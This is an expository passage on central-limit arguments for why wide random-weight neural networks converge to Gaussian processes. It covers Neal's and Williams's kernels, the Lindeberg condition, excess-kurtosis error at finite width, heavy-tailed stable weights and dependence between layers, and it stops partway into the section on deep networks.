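# Central-limit arguments for Gaussian behaviour in wide random-weight models, from neural networks to tensor factorisations

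## Random-weight models and what a Gaussian limit says

A random-weight model is a parametric function whose weights come from a probability distribution. The function may be a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple units, or a tensor model, which builds a large array of coefficients from products of smaller arrays. Each draw of the weights gives a different function, so the model is a random function. In many of these models, the output is a sum of small random terms, one for each unit in a hidden layer or each value of an internal index of the tensor. As the number of terms grows, the random function often approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Radford Neal showed this in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer, and later work extended the idea to deep networks and factorised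 tensors.

These results rely on the central limit theorem, which states that a suitably scaled sum of many independent random terms is close to Gaussian. The classical form requires independence, and much of the difficulty is in determining whether the terms in a given model are independent.

### Why the weights are random

One practical reason to study random networks, given by Hanin (2021) in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, is that they are the initial conditions of training. Most algorithms that train neural networks are variants of gradient descent and start from random weights. The output of one freshly initialised network is of little interest by itself, because no draw of the weights is special. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, studies the whole ensemble of networks through its averages, such as the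 mean output $E[f(x)]$ and the second moment $E[f(x)f(x')]$.

The other reason comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian modeller puts a prior distribution on the weights to express what seems plausible before seeing any data, then uses Bayes' theorem to turn the prior into a posterior distribution given the data.

In both settings the distribution over functions matters more than the one over weights. Swapping two hidden units of a network, connections and all, changes the list of weights and leaves the function exactly as it was. For the Bayesian case Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, gives a short derivation. Let $\mathbf f$ be the model's values at the training inputs, $f_*$ its value at a new input, and $\mathbf t$ the noisy targets. The probability of the targets depends on the weights only through $\mathbf f$, so the weights integrate out:

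$$p(f_* \mid \mathbf t) = \frac{1}{p(\mathbf t)} \int p(\mathbf t \mid \mathbf f)\, p(f_*, \mathbf f)\, d\mathbf f .$$

Only the joint prior over function values, $p(f_*, \mathbf f)$, remains on the right-hand side. Two priors over weights that induce the same $p(f_*, \mathbf f)$ therefore give the same predictions, however much they differ.

Working out which functions a given weight prior favours is harder. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the Bayesian approach makes little sense if nobody understands the prior assumptions. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) still gives ambiguity about the functions that weight priors induce as one reason to specify prior beliefs directly on functions.

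Even a tiny model with Gaussian weights can define a non-Gaussian function. If $a$ and $b$ are independent standard Gaussians, the slope of $f(x) = abx$ is a product of two Gaussians, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian of the same variance. The random line $g(x) = a + bx$ is linear in its weights, so its values are exactly Gaussian.

A Gaussian limit describes the function a model computes before it has been fitted to any data. Its consequences for learning require separate arguments.

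### Gaussian processes and convergence

Formally, a Gaussian process is a family of random variables $f(x)$, one for each input $x$, such that for every finite list of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ the vector $(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_m))$ has a multivariate Gaussian distribution. The distributions of these vectors are the finite-dimensional distributions of the random function. A Gaussian vector's mean and covariance fix its distribution, so two functions fix all the finite-dimensional distributions of a Gaussian process: the mean $E[f(x)]$, which is usually zero in what follows, and the covariance function, or kernel,

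$$k(x, x') = \mathrm{Cov}(f(x), f(x')).$$

For the random line above, $k(x,x') = 1 + xx'$. A kernel must be symmetric and positive semi-definite, meaning that $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) \ge 0$ for all inputs and coefficients. The sum cannot be negative because it is the variance of $\sum_i c_i f(x_i)$. Conversely, every symmetric positive semi-definite function is the kernel of some mean-zero Gaussian process, as Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) recall in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*.

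Proving that a model's output is Gaussian at each single input does not prove that the model is a Gaussian process, because the definition requires the outputs at different inputs to be jointly Gaussian. For example, let $Z$ be a standard Gaussian and let $S$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of $Z$. Then $Z$ and $SZ$ are each standard Gaussian, and their covariance is zero. But their sum is zero with probability $1/2$, which is impossible for a Gaussian variable with positive variance, so the pair is not jointly Gaussian.

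A model of finite width is usually only approximately Gaussian, so the theorems concern convergence in distribution. A sequence of random vectors $X_n$ converges in distribution to $X$ if $E[h(X_n)] \to E[h(X)]$ for every bounded continuous function $h$. For single random variables, this is equivalent to $P(X_n \le c) \to P(X \le c)$ at every $c$ where $P(X \le c)$ is continuous in $c$.

For random functions, the usual first step is to prove that every finite-dimensional distribution converges. This settles any question that involves finitely many inputs, but not every question about the whole function. For example, take a function on $[0,1]$ that is zero except for a spike of height 1 and width $1/n$ at a uniformly random place. The probability that the spike covers any of a fixed finite set of inputs goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the finite-dimensional distributions converge to those of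 the zero function, yet the maximum of the function is 1 for every $n$. Matthews and colleagues state their theorem for countable sets of inputs, where finite-dimensional convergence is enough, and note that it does not cover continuity or boundedness. Hanin proves the stronger result that the networks converge as random continuous functions on any compact set of inputs.

### Predictions in closed form

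Gaussian processes are a convenient limit because Bayesian inference with them is linear algebra. Suppose the targets are $t_i = f(x_i) + \text{noise}$, with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix with entries $k(x_i, x_j)$ and $\mathbf k_*$ the vector with entries $k(x_*, x_i)$. Then $f(x_*)$ given the data is Gaussian, with

$$\text{mean} = \mathbf k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf t, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf k_* .$$

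Suppose the random line is observed once, at $x = 1$, with value $t = 1.5$ and noise variance 1. The kernel gives $k(1,1) = 2$, $k(2,1) = 3$ and $k(2,2) = 5$. The prediction at $x_* = 2$ has mean $3 \times 1.5/(2+1) = 1.5$ and variance $5 - 9/3 = 2$, down from 5 before the observation. At $x_* = -1$, the kernel value $k(-1,1)$ is zero, so the mean stays at 0 and the variance at 2. Computing with the weights gives the same mean at $x_* = 2$, since $a$ and $b$ each have posterior mean 0.5 and $0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1.5$.

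The posterior over the whole function is again a Gaussian process, with its own mean and covariance functions (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*). With $m$ training points, the slowest step is inverting an $m \times m$ matrix, which takes time of order $m^3$. A finite Bayesian neural network generally has no closed-form posterior, so its users draw random samples from the posterior instead, which is slow. On a data set of 100 points, Matthews and colleagues needed 44 hours on ten processor cores to sample the posterior of a network with three hidden layers of 50 units, compared with seconds for the corresponding Gaussian process.

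### The central limit theorem

Let $X_1, X_2, \dots$ be independent random variables with the same distribution, mean zero and finite variance $\sigma^2$. The central limit theorem states that

$$S_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \sum_{j=1}^n X_j \;\longrightarrow\; N(0, \sigma^2) \quad \text{in distribution.}$$

The factor $1/\sqrt n$ keeps the variance of $S_n$ at $\sigma^2$ for every $n$. The standard proof, which Rinaldo (2018), in *Characteristic Functions and CLT*, presents in full, uses the characteristic function $\varphi(t) = E[e^{itX_1}]$, because independence turns the characteristic function of a sum into a product. Near zero $\varphi(t) = 1 - \sigma^2 t^2/2 + o(t^2)$, so the characteristic function of $S_n$ is

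$$\varphi(t/\sqrt n)^n = \left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2 t^2}{2n} + o(1/n)\right)^n \longrightarrow e^{-\sigma^2 t^2/2},$$

which belongs to the Gaussian. The mean and variance of $X_1$ survive the limit. Everything else about its distribution sits in the $o(1/n)$ term and disappears.

The terms need not have identical distributions. In a model that grows, the distribution of each term may itself change with the size, and the Lindeberg–Feller version of the theorem allows for this. For each $n$ it takes a fresh row of independent mean-zero terms $X_{n,k}$ whose variances add up to $\sigma_n^2$, and it requires that for every $\varepsilon > 0$

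$$\frac{1}{\sigma_n^2} \sum_k E\left[X_{n,k}^2 \, \mathbf 1(|X_{n,k}| \ge \varepsilon \sigma_n)\right] \to 0 .$$

In words, values that are large compared with the whole sum must contribute a vanishing share of the variance. Rinaldo illustrates the boundary with independent variables that equal 0 or 1. If the $k$-th equals 1 with probability $1/k$, the variance of the sum grows like $\log n$, and the centred and rescaled sum becomes Gaussian. If the probability is $1/k^2$ instead, the theorem does not apply, because the variance stays bounded and a few early terms largely determine the sum.

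Finite variance is "essentially necessary" for a Gaussian limit (UW-Madison, *Stat 609 Lecture 20*, 2015). The Cauchy distribution lacks it, and the average of $n$ independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them, so adding terms never brings the sum closer to a Gaussian.

Williams considers a network whose output weights share a random variance. The terms of the output are uncorrelated but not independent, because a large value of one makes a large shared variance more likely, and hence large values of the others. The central limit theorem therefore does not apply to their sum. For a fixed variance the sum does approach a Gaussian, but averaging over the variance gives a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, however many units the network has.

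A Gaussian process must be jointly Gaussian at any finite set of inputs, so the argument uses the multivariate central limit theorem. The model can be written as $f_n(x) = n^{-1/2} \sum_j h_j(x)$, where the $h_j$ are independent random functions with the same distribution and mean zero. At fixed inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the values of each term form a vector $V_j = (h_j(x_1), \dots, h_j(x_m))$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The entries of one $V_j$ usually depend on each other because they share weights, but the theorem only requires independence between different $j$.

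The proof goes through a result known as the Cramér–Wold device: random vectors converge in distribution to a limit if and only if every fixed linear combination of their entries converges to the same combination of the limit's entries. So take any coefficients $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$. The combination

$$\sum_i \alpha_i f_n(x_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \sum_{j=1}^n \alpha^\top V_j$$

is a scaled sum of independent, identically distributed single numbers with variance $\alpha^\top \Sigma \alpha$. The ordinary theorem sends it to $N(0, \alpha^\top \Sigma \alpha)$, which is exactly the distribution of $\alpha^\top G$ for a Gaussian vector $G$ with covariance $\Sigma$. This works for every $\alpha$, so the whole vector of outputs converges to $N(0, \Sigma)$. The pair $(Z, SZ)$ from earlier fails this test at $\alpha = (1,1)$.

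### Excess kurtosis

The theorem by itself does not say how close a finite sum is to its limit. A simple gauge is the excess kurtosis, which for a mean-zero variable $X$ is

$$\kappa(X) = \frac{E[X^4]}{E[X^2]^2} - 3 .$$

It is zero for a Gaussian and typically positive for distributions with heavier tails. Suppose the terms of $S_n$ have a finite fourth moment, and expand $S_n^4$. By independence and mean zero, the only products with non-zero expectation are the $n$ fourth powers and the $3n(n-1)$ products of two different squares:

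$$E[S_n^4] = \frac{1}{n^2}\left( n E[X_1^4] + 3n(n-1)\sigma^4 \right).$$

Dividing by $\sigma^4$ and subtracting 3 leaves

$$\kappa(S_n) = \frac{\kappa(X_1)}{n} .$$

The product $ab$ of two independent standard Gaussians has fourth moment $3 \times 3 = 9$, so its excess kurtosis is 6. A scaled sum of ten independent copies of this product has excess kurtosis 0.6, and a sum of a hundred has 0.06.

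In *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024), Halverson derives the same scaling more generally, using cumulants. The $r$-th cumulant of $X$ is $r!$ times the coefficient of $J^r$ in the power series of $\log E[e^{JX}]$. Cumulants of independent variables add, and the factor $1/\sqrt n$ multiplies the $r$-th cumulant by $n^{-r/2}$, so the $r$-th cumulant of $S_n$ is $n^{1-r/2}$ times that of a single term. The variance ($r=2$) therefore does not change with $n$, while the third cumulant falls as $1/\sqrt n$ and the fourth as $1/n$. Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, so it also falls as $1/n$.

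The $1/n$ rule can fail when the terms are not independent. For example, if the terms are Gaussian with a shared variance that is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the excess kurtosis of $S_n$ is 0.75 for every $n$.

Nonzero excess kurtosis rules out a Gaussian distribution, but a non-Gaussian variable can also have zero excess kurtosis. For example, a variable that takes only three values, 0 with probability 2/3 and $\pm\sqrt 3$ with probability 1/6 each, has variance 1 and fourth moment 3, so its excess kurtosis is 0.

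### The order of the argument

A central-limit argument for a random-weight model has seven steps, best taken in this order.

1. Write the output as a sum, and name the index it runs over. In a network this is usually the hidden unit, and the number of terms is the width. In a tensor model it is an internal index, and the number of terms is the rank.
2. Set the scale of the weights so that the variance of the output neither vanishes nor explodes as terms are added.
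3. Check independence by listing the weights that each term uses. Two terms with a weight in common are generally dependent, even when their correlation is zero.
4. Prove joint Gaussianity: fix finitely many inputs and arbitrary coefficients, then apply the one-dimensional theorem to the combination.
5. Compute the covariance function. With independent terms of mean zero it is the expected product of one term's values at two inputs, times the number of terms.
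6. If the model has several widths or ranks, fix how they grow. Sending them to infinity one after another is a sequential limit, and letting them grow together is a simultaneous limit. A proof of the first does not automatically cover the second.
7. Measure the error at finite size, by excess kurtosis or by a distance between distributions.

For the model $f_n(x) = n^{-1/2} \sum_j a_j b_j x$, with all weights independent standard Gaussians, each step can be checked in one line. Different terms share no weights, the kernel is $xx'$, only one size grows, and the excess kurtosis at any non-zero input is $6/n$. Adding another layer of weights gives $f_n(x) = n^{-1} \sum_i \sum_j c_i B_{ij} a_j x$, which has $n^2$ terms and still has variance $x^2$. The third step fails for this model because every pair of terms with the same $i$ shares the weight $c_i$.

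## Setting the weight scale for one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer of $H$ units computes

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^H v_j\, \varphi(w_j \cdot x + a_j).$$

Unit $j$ computes a weighted sum of the inputs with weights $w_j$, adds a bias $a_j$, and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function $\varphi$. The network's output is the sum of the units' values weighted by $v_j$, plus a bias $b$. Neal (1994) worked out how this output function behaves when all the weights are random and the number of units $H$ goes to infinity, first in a technical report and then in the doctoral thesis *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*.

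Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, recalls that practitioners around 1990 often used few hidden units to prevent overfitting, although the function they wanted to learn was seldom a sum of three tanh curves. A Bayesian would rather use many units, which requires a prior that still makes sense as their number grows. The result drew little attention for years, and Halverson guesses this was because the field had turned from neural networks to other methods.

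### The variance of the output weights

Suppose the output weights are independent with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and the pairs $(w_j, a_j)$ are independent of them and of each other, all with the same distribution. The bias $b$ is independent of everything else, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$. Write $\varphi_j(x)$ for the value of unit $j$ at input $x$. In the expansion of $f(x)^2$, products of two different units have mean zero because $E[v_j v_k] = 0$, so

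$$\mathrm{Var}\, f(x) = \sigma_b^2 + H s^2\, E[\varphi(x)^2].$$

The last expectation involves a single unit and does not change with $H$. The variance of the hidden layer's contribution therefore converges to a finite, non-zero value only if $s^2$ falls as $1/H$. Neal sets $s^2 = \sigma_v^2/H$ for a constant $\sigma_v^2$, which makes the typical size of an output weight proportional to $H^{-1/2}$. *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (2026) still uses this scale.

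For a unit with $E[\varphi(x)^2] = 0.5$, the standard deviation of the sum over hidden units behaves as follows.

| Standard deviation of each $v_j$ | $H = 100$ | $H = 10{,}000$ | As $H \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 7.1 | 71 | diverges |
| $H^{-1/2}$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | stays at 0.71 |
| $H^{-1}$ | 0.071 | 0.0071 | vanishes |

In the last row only the bias remains, so the network outputs the constant $b$ for every input. If the weights also have mean $m/H$, the law of large numbers gives an additional term $m\,E[\varphi(x)]$, which depends on the input but is the same for every draw of the weights.

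### From independent units to a Gaussian process

Write $v_j = c_j/\sqrt H$, where the $c_j$ have variance $\sigma_v^2$ and a distribution that does not depend on $H$. Then

$$f(x) - b = \frac{1}{\sqrt H} \sum_{j=1}^H c_j\, \varphi_j(x).$$

Each term has its own weights $c_j$, $w_j$ and $a_j$, so the terms are independent and identically distributed.

The Cramér–Wold argument then gives joint Gaussianity at any finite set of inputs if the terms have finite variance. Williams assumes a bounded activation function, which guarantees finite variance. Unbounded functions such as $\max(0, z)$ also satisfy this condition when the input weights are Gaussian.

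With a Gaussian bias $b$, the limit is a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_v^2\, E[\varphi(x)\varphi(x')].$$

The bias has to be Gaussian from the start, because it is a single term and is not averaged. The limit is universal in the output weights, meaning that it depends only on their mean and variance. For example, coin flips $c_j = \pm\sigma_v$ give the same limit as Gaussian weights. The input weights, however, pass through $\varphi$ before any averaging over units, so their whole distribution affects $E[\varphi(x)\varphi(x')]$.

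Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, present the argument by another route, for Gaussian output weights. Hold the hidden layer fixed. The output is then linear in Gaussian variables, so it is exactly Gaussian at every width, with covariance

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{H} \sum_{j=1}^H \varphi_j(x)\varphi_j(x').$$

This covariance is random because it depends on the input weights, but by the law of large numbers it converges to $k(x,x')$ as the width grows. At finite width, the network is Gaussian conditional on the input weights, and it differs from a Gaussian process only because its covariance is random. Proofs for deeper networks often start from this conditionally Gaussian form.

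The central-limit argument can fail when output weights have unequal distributions, even if all their variances are finite. In *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, Der and Lee take $v_j = \pm 2^{-j}$ with equal probability and hidden units that output $+1$ or $-1$. The sum is then a random binary expansion, and its limit at each input is uniformly distributed on $[-1, 1]$. The first unit contributes three quarters of the total variance, so the Lindeberg condition fails. Der and Lee prove that the limit is Gaussian whenever the output weights satisfy the Lindeberg condition. Independent weights with a common bound satisfy it, for example, as long as their total variance grows without limit before rescaling.

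### Smooth and rough functions

The kernel also determines how quickly the random function varies. The bias cancels in a difference of two outputs, which leaves

$$E[(f(x) - f(x'))^2] = \sigma_v^2\, E[(\varphi(x) - \varphi(x'))^2].$$

If $\varphi$ is smooth, like tanh, and the input weights are Gaussian, each unit's output changes in proportion to $|x - x'|$ when the inputs are close. The mean squared change is then proportional to $|x-x'|^2$, and the random functions are smooth. A step unit, which jumps from $-1$ to $+1$, changes only if its step falls between the two inputs. This happens with probability proportional to $|x-x'|$, and the output then changes by 2 however close the inputs are. The mean squared change is therefore proportional to $|x-x'|$, as in Brownian motion, whose paths are continuous but nowhere differentiable.

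Neal (1996) obtains both cases in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, along with fractional Brownian priors, in which the mean squared change is proportional to some other power of the distance. The power depends on the activation function and the prior for the input weights. Mixing gentle and steep units can give a power between 1 and 2. For example, the units can be $\tanh(r(x-c))$ on the line, with random centres $c$ and random steepness $r$, where the probability that $r$ exceeds $t$ falls as $t^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. For two inputs a distance $\delta$ apart, units steeper than $1/\delta$ act like steps. They make up a share of order $\delta^\beta$ of all units and contribute $\delta^{1+\beta}$ to the mean squared change. A gentler unit contributes about $r\delta^2$ on average, and averaging over $r$ up to $1/\delta$ gives $\delta^{1+\beta}$ again. As $\beta$ falls towards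 0, the functions become nearly as rough as Brownian motion.

### Several outputs from one hidden layer

A network with two outputs, $f_1$ and $f_2$, computes both from the same hidden units, with separate output weights $v_{j1}$ and $v_{j2}$. If these weights are independent with mean zero, the outputs have zero covariance at every pair of inputs. At finite width the outputs are still dependent, because input weights that make the hidden values large tend to make both outputs large in absolute value.

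Neal notes that the dependence between the two outputs disappears in the limit. By the central limit theorem, the outputs become jointly Gaussian, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. Making $v_{j1}$ and $v_{j2}$ dependent but uncorrelated would not prevent this, since the limiting distribution depends only on the covariances. Data about one output therefore no longer inform predictions of the other.

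### Williams's kernel for the error-function unit

Neal's argument gives the kernel as an expectation over the weights of a single unit. Williams evaluated it in closed form for two activation functions. One is the error function,

$$\mathrm{erf}(z) = \frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^z e^{-t^2}\,dt,$$

an S-shaped curve that rises from $-1$ to $1$ and closely resembles tanh. Let the input weights and hidden biases be independent Gaussians with variances $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$. Then $A = w\cdot x + a$ and $B = w\cdot x' + a$ are jointly Gaussian, with covariance

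$$C(x,x') = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_w^2\, x\cdot x'.$$

Williams computes $E[\mathrm{erf}(A)\,\mathrm{erf}(B)]$ by inserting a parameter into the integral, differentiating with respect to it and integrating by parts. A shorter derivation replaces each error function by the sign of a noisy variable. If $\eta$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/2$, then $z + \eta$ is positive with probability $(1 + \mathrm{erf}(z))/2$, so $\mathrm{erf}(z) = E[\mathrm{sign}(z+\eta)]$. With an independent copy $\eta'$ for the second input,

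$$E[\mathrm{erf}(A)\,\mathrm{erf}(B)] = E[\mathrm{sign}(A+\eta)\,\mathrm{sign}(B+\eta')].$$

The two noisy variables are jointly Gaussian with some correlation $\rho$. Up to scale, they are the projections of a standard Gaussian vector in the plane onto two directions at an angle $\theta = \arccos\rho$. The direction of that vector is uniformly random, so the projections have opposite signs with probability $\theta/\pi$. The expected product of the signs is therefore $1 - 2\theta/\pi$, which equals $(2/\pi)\arcsin\rho$. The noise adds $1/2$ to each variance and nothing to the covariance. Substituting the resulting $\rho$ gives Williams's formula:

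$$E[\varphi(x)\varphi(x')] = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2C(x,x')}{\sqrt{(1+2C(x,x))(1+2C(x',x'))}} .$$

Take a single input variable with $\sigma_a = \sigma_w = \sigma_v = 1$ and $\sigma_b = 0$, and compare the inputs 0 and 1. Here $C(0,0) = 1$, $C(0,1) = 1$ and $C(1,1) = 2$, so

$$k(0,0) = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.465, \quad k(1,1) = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\tfrac{4}{5} \approx 0.590, \quad k(0,1) = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\tfrac{2}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 0.345 .$$

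The outputs at $0$ and $1$ have correlation 0.66. The outputs at $1$ and $-1$ have zero covariance, because $C(1,-1) = 0$. For inputs far from the origin, the expectation approaches $1 - 2\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is now the angle between the two inputs. The outputs at opposite inputs then have correlation close to $-1$, since the inputs lie on opposite sides of most of the sigmoids.

Williams's other activation function is a Gaussian bump of width $\sigma_g$ around a random centre, with the centres spread around the origin with standard deviation $\sigma_u$. The kernel is a Gaussian function of $x - x'$, multiplied by factors that decay away from the origin. As $\sigma_u$ grows, these factors flatten, and the kernel approaches a multiple of $\exp(-|x-x'|^2/4\sigma_g^2)$, a standard choice in Gaussian process regression. But spreading the centres leaves fewer bumps near any given input,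 so $\sigma_v^2$ must grow to keep the output variance fixed, and Williams points out that the central limit theorem no longer applies if $\sigma_v^2$ becomes infinite. In $d$ dimensions, roughly $H(\sigma_g/\sigma_u)^d$ bumps cover a given input, and the output there is close to Gaussian only if this number is large. *Computation with Infinite Neural Networks* (Williams, 1998) covers the same two activation functions.

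### Networks of finite width

Williams also compared the predictions of finite Bayesian networks with those of the matching Gaussian process, using error-function units and one input. The networks usually needed hundreds of hidden units to perform similarly to the Gaussian process, though 10 seemed enough for some data sets.

The excess kurtosis gives an exact figure in simple cases. Consider a network without biases, with Gaussian weights and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\varphi(z) = \max(0, z)$. At a fixed non-zero input, $z = w\cdot x$ is Gaussian with some variance $\tau^2$. Setting the negative half to zero halves both even moments, so $E[\varphi^2] = \tau^2/2$ and $E[\varphi^4] = 3\tau^4/2$. The ratio $E[\varphi^4]/E[\varphi^2]^2$ is therefore 6. The same ratio for the Gaussian output weight is 3, and independence multiplies the two:

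$$\frac{E[(v\varphi)^4]}{E[(v\varphi)^2]^2} = 3 \times 6 = 18 .$$

Each term has excess kurtosis 15, so the output has excess kurtosis $15/H$, which is 0.15 at $H = 100$. With coin-flip output weights, each term has kurtosis 6, or excess kurtosis 3, so the output has excess kurtosis $3/H$. Both networks have the same Gaussian limit, but the one with coin-flip weights approaches it faster.

The same moments measure how far two outputs of this network are from independent. With Gaussian output weights, the correlation between $f_1(x)^2$ and $f_2(x)^2$ is $5/(2H+15)$, which is 0.29 for one hidden unit and 0.023 for a hundred.

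A check at one input can be misleading. Suppose the units output $\pm 1$ and the output weights are Gaussian. Each term $v_j\varphi_j(x)$ is then itself Gaussian, so $f(x)$ is exactly Gaussian at every input and every width, even $H = 1$. The difference $f(x) - f(x')$, however, involves only the units whose step separates the two inputs. If a unit does this with probability $p$, the difference has excess kurtosis

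$$\frac{3(1-p)}{pH}.$$

For inputs so close that $p = 0.01$, this is 2.97 at $H = 100$, where one unit separates them on average. A width that is large enough for distant inputs can therefore be far too small for close ones.

### Output weights with infinite variance

All of this requires output weights with finite variance. Neal also considered priors with infinite variance, based on the symmetric stable distributions. These have characteristic function $\exp(-\sigma^\alpha|t|^\alpha)$, with scale $\sigma > 0$ and index $0 < \alpha \le 2$. The case $\alpha = 2$ is Gaussian and $\alpha = 1$ is Cauchy. For $\alpha < 2$, the variance is infinite because the probability of a value beyond $t$ falls only as $t^{-\alpha}$.

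The sum of $H$ independent stable variables has the same distribution as one of them multiplied by $H^{1/\alpha}$, so the output weights must shrink as $H^{-1/\alpha}$. For Cauchy weights the scale is $1/H$, which would reduce a network with finite-variance weights to a constant.

With heavy-tailed weights, single units can still contribute a substantial share of the output in a wide network. If $v_j$ is a standard Cauchy variable divided by $H$, then $|v_j|$ exceeds a level $c$ with probability close to $2/(\pi c H)$. The expected number of such units among all $H$ is therefore about $2/(\pi c)$ at any large width. For $c = 1$ it is 0.64, and the chance of at least one such unit is 47 per cent. Neal describes the limiting weights as a Poisson process, in which the numbers of weights in separate ranges are independent Poisson variables. With Gaussian weights of standard deviation $H^{-1/2}$,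 a weight of 1 is already ten standard deviations from zero at $H = 100$. Neal was interested in heavy-tailed priors because individually important units could represent "hidden features" of the data. Two outputs can share such features if the weights leaving the same unit are dependent, whereas in the Gaussian limit uncorrelated weights always give independent outputs.

Neal showed that the output at a single input has a stable distribution, but had only simulations for several inputs together. Der and Lee proved the joint result. For a bounded activation function, inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and no output bias, the characteristic function of the limit at $t = (t_1, \dots, t_m)$ is

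$$\exp\Big(-\sigma^\alpha\, E\Big|\sum_i t_i\varphi(x_i)\Big|^\alpha\Big).$$

This follows from conditioning on the hidden layer. A weighted sum of stable variables is again stable, and its scale, raised to the power $\alpha$, is $\sigma^\alpha$ times the average of $|\sum_i t_i\varphi_j(x_i)|^\alpha$ over the units. By the law of large numbers, this average converges to the expectation in the formula. When $\alpha = 2$, the exponent is quadratic in $t$, so the limit is again a Gaussian process. With step units, Der and Lee find that the limit behaves locally like Lévy motion, which is related to Brownian motion but has paths that jump.

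A form of universality still holds, because Der and Lee allow any output weights whose tails match those of a stable distribution closely enough. *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves a version for deeper networks, in which each layer may have its own tail index.

The activation function, however, can now change the scale. In the Gaussian case it affects only the kernel. Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2022), in *Large-width asymptotics for ReLU neural networks with α-Stable initializations*, give stable weights with the same index to both layers. For ReLU units the correct factor is $(H\log H)^{-1/\alpha}$. The plain factor $H^{-1/\alpha}$ works when $E|\varphi|^\alpha$ is finite, and a ReLU unit fed by stable weights just misses this condition, which accounts for the logarithm. Their formula for the limit describes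 a surprisingly simple random function,

$$f(x) = \sum_i \big(A_i \max(0, x_i) + B_i \max(0, -x_i)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the input coordinates and the $A_i$ and $B_i$ are independent stable variables. In the units that dominate the sum, one input weight dwarfs the rest, so the limit has no interactions between coordinates. *Infinitely wide limits for deep Stable neural networks* (2023) also treats activations that grow faster than linearly. For $\varphi(z) = z^3$ the cubed variable has tail index $\alpha/3$, and the scale becomes $H^{-3/\alpha}$.

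*Wide stable neural networks* (Soto, 2024) extends convergence at finitely many inputs to convergence of whole random functions on bounded domains, for activations that grow more slowly than linearly. Much less is known about the speed of convergence, and *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) cites a single result for stable weights.

Prediction is harder than in the Gaussian case because a stable process with $\alpha < 2$ has no covariance function to use in the regression formulas. In 2022 Neal saw no feasible way to do inference directly with the limiting process. Loría and Bhadra (2023), in *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a way for sign units. A symmetric stable variable is a Gaussian with a random variance, so the limit is a Gaussian process once certain random scales are fixed. Their algorithm samples these scales and applies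 the Gaussian regression formulas to each sample. The computation grows with the number of ways a hyperplane can split the $n$ training inputs, which is of order $n^d$ in $d$ dimensions, so the algorithm is practical mainly for two or three input variables. The conditional kernel remains random for every $\alpha < 2$, so the data can change it, whereas at $\alpha = 2$ it is fixed in advance. Loría (2024), in *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights*, extends the method to deeper networks and requires less computation.

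## Handling dependence between layers

A deep network passes the values of one hidden layer on to the next. Number the hidden layers from 1 to $L$, let layer $l$ have $n_l$ units, and write $z^{(l)}_i(x)$ for the pre-activation of unit $i$, the weighted sum that it computes before applying $\varphi$. The first layer computes $z^{(1)}_i(x) = b^{(1)}_i + \sum_k W^{(1)}_{ik} x_k$ from the $d$ input coordinates, and each later layer computes

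$$z^{(l+1)}_i(x) = b^{(l+1)}_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n_l} W^{(l+1)}_{ij}\, \varphi(z^{(l)}_j(x)).$$

The network's output is $z^{(L+1)}$. All weights and biases are independent with mean zero, and are Gaussian unless stated otherwise. The biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$, the first-layer weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/d$, and the weights leaving layer $l$ have variance $\sigma_w^2/n_l$, as in the one-layer case.

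The one-layer argument covers $z^{(2)}$, because each first-layer unit has its own weights, but it does not extend to $z^{(3)}$. The terms of that sum are $W^{(3)}_{ij}\varphi(z^{(2)}_j)$, and every $z^{(2)}_j$ depends on the same $n_1$ first-layer values, so the terms are dependent. This kind of dependence is easy to overlook. Hanin points out that Neal, in his thesis, calls two outputs of a one-hidden-layer network independent because their weights are independent, although this is true only in the limit of infinite width.

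### Uncorrelated but dependent units

Two units in the second layer, like two outputs of a network with one hidden layer, have zero covariance but are dependent. For example, in a ReLU network without biases, each first-layer unit outputs zero with probability $1/2$ at a given non-zero input. The whole layer therefore outputs zero with probability $2^{-n_1}$, and then every second-layer pre-activation is zero too. With $n_1 = 2$, two second-layer pre-activations are both zero with probability $1/4$. If they were independent, the probability would be $1/16$.

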